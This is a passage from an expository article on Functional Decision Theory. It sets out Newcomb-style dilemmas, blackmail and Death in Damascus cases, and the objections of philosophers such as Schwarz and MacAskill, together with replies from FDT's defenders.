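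The philosopher Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, is more hopeful. Most people do not know what function describes their decision-making. For them, "my decision algorithm" can refer to whatever algorithm they would have in the imagined situation, and they could have had a different one. The predictor in that situation then forecasts that algorithm. Kocurek thinks this reading is arguably enough for an agent to one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion problem. This reading does not help an agent who is certain which function she runs, as an AI with access to its own source code might be. Such agents were the original reason for developing FDT. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks the problem is solvable for them too, but that the best solution remains an open question.

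### A full box in plain sight

The difference between FDT and the two standard theories is clearest in a version of Newcomb's problem from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, still right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees the $1,000,000 in box B.

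CDT and EDT agents both condition on what they see. When they see a full box, taking both boxes gives them $1,001,000 and taking one gives them $1,000,000, so they take both. The predictor foresees this, so they nearly always face an empty box.

An FDT agent who sees the full box intervenes on the node for her output on seeing a full box. If that output is "one box", the predictor is right 99% of the time, and she gets the million. The other 1% of the time she finds the box empty, and a separate node determines what she does. Suppose that she would then take both boxes and collect $1,000:

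- Taking one box when B is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Taking both when B is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She leaves the $1,000 behind. (The paper contains the figure "$110,00" in this calculation, a misprint for $10,010, the value of 0.01 × $1,001,000.) An agent who compared whole policies would do the same:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
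|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

When the FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her decision function giving a different output, and in that world she would probably be looking at an empty box. She still trusts what she sees, and she does not believe that her choice causally affects the past.

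MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe FDT as CDT with two changes and separate their effects. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and she counts logical consequences as well as physical ones. In the transparent problem, an agent who chose a rule without conditioning on her observation would take one box even if she counted only physical consequences, because the predictor responds to her rule. The logical consequences matter in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, where a physical change to one player's rule would leave the other's unchanged.

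Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the transparent problem is equivalent to one that the philosopher Derek Parfit devised. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift into the city if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent values her life at $1,000,000. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying. They know this about themselves in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent expects 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 if she is someone who pays and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 if she is not, so she pays.

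Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is because death in the desert is vivid in one story and the money on the table is vivid in the other, or because cheating someone who saved your life is wrong. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But if the moral explanation is right, the intuition that one should pay the driver does not support FDT either.

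### Two letters

Yudkowsky and Soares also simplify the blackmail story from Soares and Fallenstein's paper. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives a letter saying that the program is running.

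CDT and EDT agents pay, which makes them safe to blackmail. An FDT agent compares being someone who pays with being someone who refuses. Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay:

- Paying: she always gets the letter and loses $1,000.
- Refusing: she gets the letter with probability *e* and loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average.

Refusing is better when *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09% it costs $900 on average, so she refuses. At 0.11% it costs $1,100, so she pays. (The paper has "0.011%" for this last case, but refusing would then cost only $110.)

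If the blackmailer is infallible, an agent who would refuse to pay never gets the letter. At an error rate of 0.09%, nine in every 10,000 such agents do get it. Each of them knows that the program is running and that the blackmailer has misjudged her, but still loses $1,000,000 rather than pay $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because being the kind of agent who refuses is advantageous.

In another of their dilemmas, EDT agents pay while CDT and FDT agents refuse. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying proves that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent's output affects whether the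 letter comes but not whether there are termites, so she refuses. If termites have probability *t*, refusing costs *t* × $1,000,000 on average, and paying costs (1 − *t*) × $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this case to the smoking lesion because the tickle defence does not help an EDT agent here, since she still pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

### Reasons for acting this way

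Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box. One starts from precommitment, since CDT and EDT agents with advance notice would bind themselves to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had, which saves the trouble and expense of binding yourself. Burgess and Joyce reject this step in their defence of CDT.

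The argument from the value of information starts from the standard economic principle that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because she knows that seeing the money will lead her to take both boxes. An FDT agent does not need one, because she always acts as she would have committed to act.

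Yudkowsky and Soares think these arguments get their force from the argument from utility, which is that FDT agents usually find the box full and CDT and EDT agents usually find it empty. Everyone can agree that it would be good news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. It would be strange, they say, if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents should hide from their children. They measure success by the average payoff over many encounters with the dilemma, including those in which the box is empty. If we ask only what is best for someone already looking at a full box, the answer is still to take both.

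Causal theorists have traditionally appealed to dominance, because taking both always pays $1,000 more than taking one if the boxes' contents are held fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. They compare holding the forecast fixed while changing the act to imagining that a working calculator gives 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If the agent instead holds fixed the match between forecast and act, taking one box dominates, so dominance cannot settle which hypotheticals to use.

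Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that FDT agents are deluded about what they can control. They reply that a deterministic CDT agent is in the same position, since she can really perform only one act yet does well by imagining others. An FDT agent similarly imagines different outputs of a function. They grant that refusing the blackmailer after receiving the letter is odd, and that enough such oddities might justify expecting FDT to fail in some case nobody has yet thought of.

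### Fair problems

No decision theory does best in every possible problem. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to agents who follow EDT, and FDT agents would lose. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that dilemma. They say that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems, and that they have not been able to construct one in which it loses.

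Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor ignores the agent's reasons. Joyce had argued otherwise in 1999 with a story about two women, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. In Joyce's view, Rachel can wish she were like Irene without endorsing Irene's choice, because she is wishing for Irene's options. By the time Rachel chooses, $1,000 is the most she can get. The reply in Arbital's draft is that Rachel's algorithm is deciding at that moment what type of agent she is, and that she can control her type in the same sense as her acts.

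Which problems count as fair thus depends partly on the theory. For a causal theorist, a problem is fair if the results depend only on the agent's physical act. FDT's defenders also accept problems where the results depend on how the agent is disposed to behave. The Arbital draft includes a case that looks fair only to a causal theorist. In it, a predictor would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if FDT-family agents were going to pick up a certain $20 bill, but it ignores what CDT agents do. A CDT agent picks up the bill and thinks the FDT-family agent is superstitious for leaving it.

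Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, and they illustrate the difficulty with a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who takes the same action as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents may win. The game seems unfair to the FDT agent, yet each player's result depends only on which action they take, so the informal definition does not clearly exclude it. They would rather compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent punished for matching a copy of itself, but they do not know how to find the corresponding game for each theory in general, or whether one always exists.

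## Peer review and philosophers' objections, 2017 to 2026

Two papers introduced FDT to academic philosophers, and they fared very differently. MIRI announced Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* in March 2017, ahead of a workshop in Seattle that May. *The Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version in May 2020.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal he does not name, which rejected it. He published most of his report in December 2018. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) says he advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. He thinks a few more rounds could have made it publishable, and he denies that the editors rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders. He granted that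 the paper made a significant point, but objected that it was unclear, treated rival theories inaccurately, and ignored earlier proposals like Gauthier's.

The philosopher William MacAskill posted a second critique, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, on LessWrong (MacAskill, 2019). He wanted to explain why academic decision theorists did not take FDT seriously when so many people on LessWrong did. He wrote the post quickly and apologised for its sloppiness.

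### Death in Damascus

Intuitions about Newcomb's problem are split, so Levinstein and Soares look instead for cases with a more obvious answer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* starts from a story by Gibbard and Harper. You are in Damascus when Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted where you would be, and he must now go there. His predictions are perfect. You value your life at $1,000. You can stay for nothing or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you survive only if Death goes to the other city.

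A CDT agent's preference shifts as he predicts his own choice. If he is 90% sure that he will stay, he is 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But since fleeing now looks better, he should expect to flee, which means Death is probably in Aleppo. In Joyce's version of CDT, he keeps revising until the options look equally good, which happens when he gives staying a probability of 50.05%. Joyce then permits either choice, so the agent may pay $1 to die in Aleppo. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1.

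The philosopher Arif Ahmed added a coin to the story in 2014. Fleeing is now free, and a stranger offers to sell you, for $1, a coin whose fall even Death can only guess at. If you let the coin choose your city, you have a 50% chance of survival. If you choose for yourself, you will certainly die. Let *p* be the CDT agent's probability that Death is in Damascus:

- Staying: (1 − *p*) × $1,000
- Fleeing: *p* × $1,000
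- Buying the coin: 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499

Whatever *p* is, at least one of staying and fleeing is worth $500 or more to the CDT agent, so he refuses to buy the coin and dies. The FDT agent buys it because she values both staying and fleeing at nothing.

Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a firm defender of CDT would refuse the coin in real life. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists do not think CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong, and that he knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. Levinstein and Soares also concede that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case meant to count against every standard version. In this case, you can go to either of the two cities or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. Escaping Death is again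 worth $1,000.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing Olympus has a lower payoff than either alternative in every column, so a CDT agent never climbs and dies in one of the cities with nothing. EDT and FDT agents climb and get $500. But the case has much the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, so a philosopher who is content to forgo the million in that problem can also be content to forgo the $500.

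### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted that they lacked a theory of counterpossibles, and Schwarz describes what can go wrong without one. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, but they then accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An FDT agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

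He also argues that supposing a counterpossible breaks the laws of probability. When the agent supposes that her function gives a different output, she presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that it does not. She is then certain of the axioms and also certain that something they entail is false, which no ordinary probability function allows.

This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, in the paper he refereed, that they could adapt a representation theorem of Joyce's, which proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if maximising expected utility. The theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under a supposition. It also assumes that the agent performs the act in the situation she imagines. But when an FDT agent imagines refusing a blackmailer, she mostly imagines situations in which she never gets the threat, and so never refuses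 it.

In a 2024 conference paper, Kocurek answers the worry about coherence. A theorist who states the laws of probability uses "not" and "and" in the classical way, but the agent may be using those words differently within her supposition. If she supposes "A and not-A", her sentence can have probability 1 while the proposition the theorist calls a contradiction keeps probability 0, so her probabilities still obey the laws. To find out what would follow from an impossible supposition, she considers other ways of interpreting her words. Kocurek admits that only some interpretations are reasonable and that the reasonable ones vary with context, so the method is incomplete. It also doesn't address the blackmail case, where the imagined agent never performs the act.

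Abram Demski, then at MIRI, replied to the same objection in comments under MacAskill's post. He pointed to logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything that follows from what one knows. So far, he says, it has produced only something closer to EDT. He says the difficulty would seem damning if another theory could avoid it. He thinks none can, because physics is mathematics, and an agent who imagines a different physical act must ultimately imagine different mathematics. Schwarz disagrees about CDT. He says that a CDT agent considering taking one box imagines a world where her decision function outputs one-boxing, and that nothing about such a world is impossible.

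In the forum discussion *betting on logic*, one participant argues that FDT ought to treat the axioms of arithmetic as beyond the agent's control, since CDT treats the past and the laws of nature that way. Another replies that what the axioms can prove about an agent's algorithm surely depends on what the algorithm outputs.

### Who does better?

Schwarz doubts that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. Once an agent has received the threat or can see into the transparent boxes, a CDT agent does better. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they receive threats and how often they find full boxes. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count these things, but he prefers to test a decision theory by its results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admits he cannot prove that this is the better test.

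He also offers a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do worse even over a lifetime. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, your father would probably have had none, so FDT recommends that you have a child. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 10, and not existing 0. If you think it more than 90% likely that you would not have been born had FDT recommended against children, then the expected value of staying childless is below 10, and you have the child. A CDT agent takes her existence as given, so she stays childless and lives happily.

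Commenters under Schwarz's post objected to the set-up. One argued that it gives the two agents different problems, since the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none. Another said that the father's existence did not depend on his own choice, so he had no reason to accept misery and, as an FDT agent, would have stayed childless. If the father's existence depended on the grandfather's choice in the same way, the story would need an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz replied that you need only have reason to believe your father faced the same choice. He said that CDT and EDT handle that uncertainty without paradox, and asked for a proper FDT calculation in place of "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement".

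Levinstein and Soares's journal article discusses a case, Joyce's Murder Lesion, that makes it awkward for FDT's defenders to appeal to average results. An agent can shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, for a payoff of −30. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit, for +10. Not shooting pays 0. Two-thirds of all shooters therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −16.7. In the version that Levinstein and Soares work out, some people shoot or abstain automatically, and FDT decides only for the rest. For them, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so the FDT agent shoots. Levinstein and Soares accept that shooters may do worse on average but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control, which is also how a causal theorist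 explains the two-boxer's empty box.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known case, you must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she wrote that she had expected you to take the right box, so the bomb is in the left. You are the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

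CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the left box and burns. Write *D* for the cost of this death in dollars. Before the prediction, the two policies have these expected costs:

- Taking the left box even after reading the note: 10⁻²⁴ × *D*
- Taking the right box: about $100

The first policy is cheaper unless *D* is more than 10²⁶ dollars. If death is as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the policy costs a trillionth of a dollar on average. But you have read the note, so you already know what each act will bring. Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of her situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act that has the highest payoff. He thinks every plausible decision theory must respect this principle.

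Demski replies that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should score agents by the probabilities in that account, as UDT does. On this view, someone who burns has lost a bet that she had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, and her complaint is like a gambler's who judges a good bet by one losing roll. If the predictor never erred, an agent who takes the left box could not find the bomb there, an idea Demski takes from MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017).

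MacAskill had already objected to judging choices by the probabilities you held before you learned something new. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since learned that you prefer hummus. Choosing by your old probabilities seems to mean eating avocado. Demski answers that an agent who chooses a response to each state of information will pick "hummus if I turn out to like hummus", which is also best by the old probabilities. This resolves the sandwich example, but in Bomb the best box by the old probabilities still differs from the best box given the note. Demski mainly aims to show that burning is optimal in one coherent sense, "whether or not one agrees with it".

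Another commenter noticed that MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, it takes the left box. A real agent who then finds a bomb knows that the predictor has made her one mistake, and UDT also recommends the right box. If the simulation does see a bomb, an agent who sees one cannot tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about whichever copy she is, she will take the right box, because her choice does not affect her if she is the simulation. UDT cannot represent that kind of selfishness, because its utility function is defined over histories of the world, which do not mark anyone as "me". The commenter thinks this is a problem for applying UDT to humans, who are plausibly selfish in this way, but not for designing an AI, which need not be.

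### Which predictors count

The predictor in Bomb runs a simulation, but MacAskill points out that most predictors would not. For example, a predictor might know only an agent's nationality, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT then seems to treat the prediction as only correlated with the agent's choice, and so recommends two-boxing. On this reading, an FDT agent takes both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

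In the workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death runs a copy, or nearly a copy, of your decision procedure. In the journal version, he might instead look you up in an appointment book, and if the book is reliable, its contents depend on your algorithm's output. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likewise describes the predictor as using a different function that takes the agent's function as an input. But the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also describes a predictor who looks only at eye colour, knowing that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both. Demski is willing to accept such verdicts. MacAskill thinks accepting them gives up much of FDT's appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

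FDT's recommendations can also change abruptly in odd ways. Suppose a physical process inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the process instead works through a second agent, who inspects it and puts in the money, FDT apparently recommends taking one box. As we imagine the second agent going from very simple to more sophisticated, the recommendation must change at some point. Demski thinks this is no worse than in any theory of expected utility, where raising an option's value from 0.999 to just over 1 can change the choice if the alternative is worth 1.

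MacAskill's deeper worry is that no fact determines whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The machine computes something different if the sign means "negative" there too, but does the same sums in another notation if it means "positive", and its circuitry doesn't determine which meaning is correct. A very permissive account of what counts as running an algorithm might imply that some part of the US economy runs the same one as you, and you would then have to imagine the economy changing with your choice. Demski agrees that a good account must avoid this, but he still wants one because he thinks questions such as whether an organism is suffering depend on which computations occur inside it.

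### Judging acts and judging people

MacAskill thinks causal theorists can keep what is attractive in FDT by using CDT to assess the effects of anything, including characters and rules as well as acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even if it is best to be a cooperative person, provided that others can tell what you are like or that you will face more such dilemmas. He sees no contradiction, since the act and the disposition are different things. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure an agent should run, a question CDT and EDT were never meant to answer. He also thinks the best procedure for a real brain would be a set of rough heuristics.

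Schwarz would get cooperation by changing what the agent wants. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A twin who cares about her sister's sentence as much as her own wants the lowest total. If her sister stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If her sister confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so a CDT agent who cares about her sister in this way can stay silent. A CDT agent with enough pride will also refuse to pay a blackmailer. Someone who replied to Schwarz in 2022 objected that he confuses an agent's goals with her strategy for reaching them.

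Demski answers that MacAskill's own approach leads back to FDT. We can assess an algorithm's output on a given input, among other things, and by causal standards "left" is the best output in Bomb, so long as changing the output also changes the simulation. Demski also repeats the self-modification argument that CDT and EDT agents would often replace their own procedure with FDT. MacAskill can accept this as a point about which procedure to install, but he denies that it shows which act is rational once the bomb is in front of you.

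### The argument in 2025 and 2026

LessWrong users were still arguing about MacAskill's critique seven years later. "Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems" appeared in August 2025. "Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory" and "Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as 'commitment theory'" followed in July 2026, within ten days of a new attack by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog.

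That attack, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), also argues against avoiding counterpossibles by having the agent ask what she would expect if she *learned* that her algorithm outputs a certain act. FDT would then become an updateless form of EDT, and she would give up smoking in the lesion problem, as an EDT agent does. If she counts only what she would learn about other algorithms, the critic changes the story so that an algorithm checks for the lesion and damages her health if it finds one, and she gives up smoking again. Defenders therefore need a measure of how one algorithm depends on another that is not just a correlation between their outputs, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that there is one.

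The post also describes a similar but more gruesome case than Bomb. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those it predicts will cut off one of their legs thirty years later, for no benefit. Waking is very good for you, so FDT recommends cutting off the leg, even though by then you have already been awake for thirty years.

Bentham's Bulldog wrote in a post that almost no academic decision theorist accepts FDT, counting Levinstein as an exception. According to a correction to the post, Levinstein, who co-wrote the only journal article on FDT in this list of papers, does not accept the theory either.

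One reader who favours LessWrong's decision theories agreed that Bomb is a hard case but objected to calling FDT "devoid of genuine content". The reader thinks the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation could, in principle, settle whether two systems run the same algorithm. The reader says that, on this account, MacAskill's two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.
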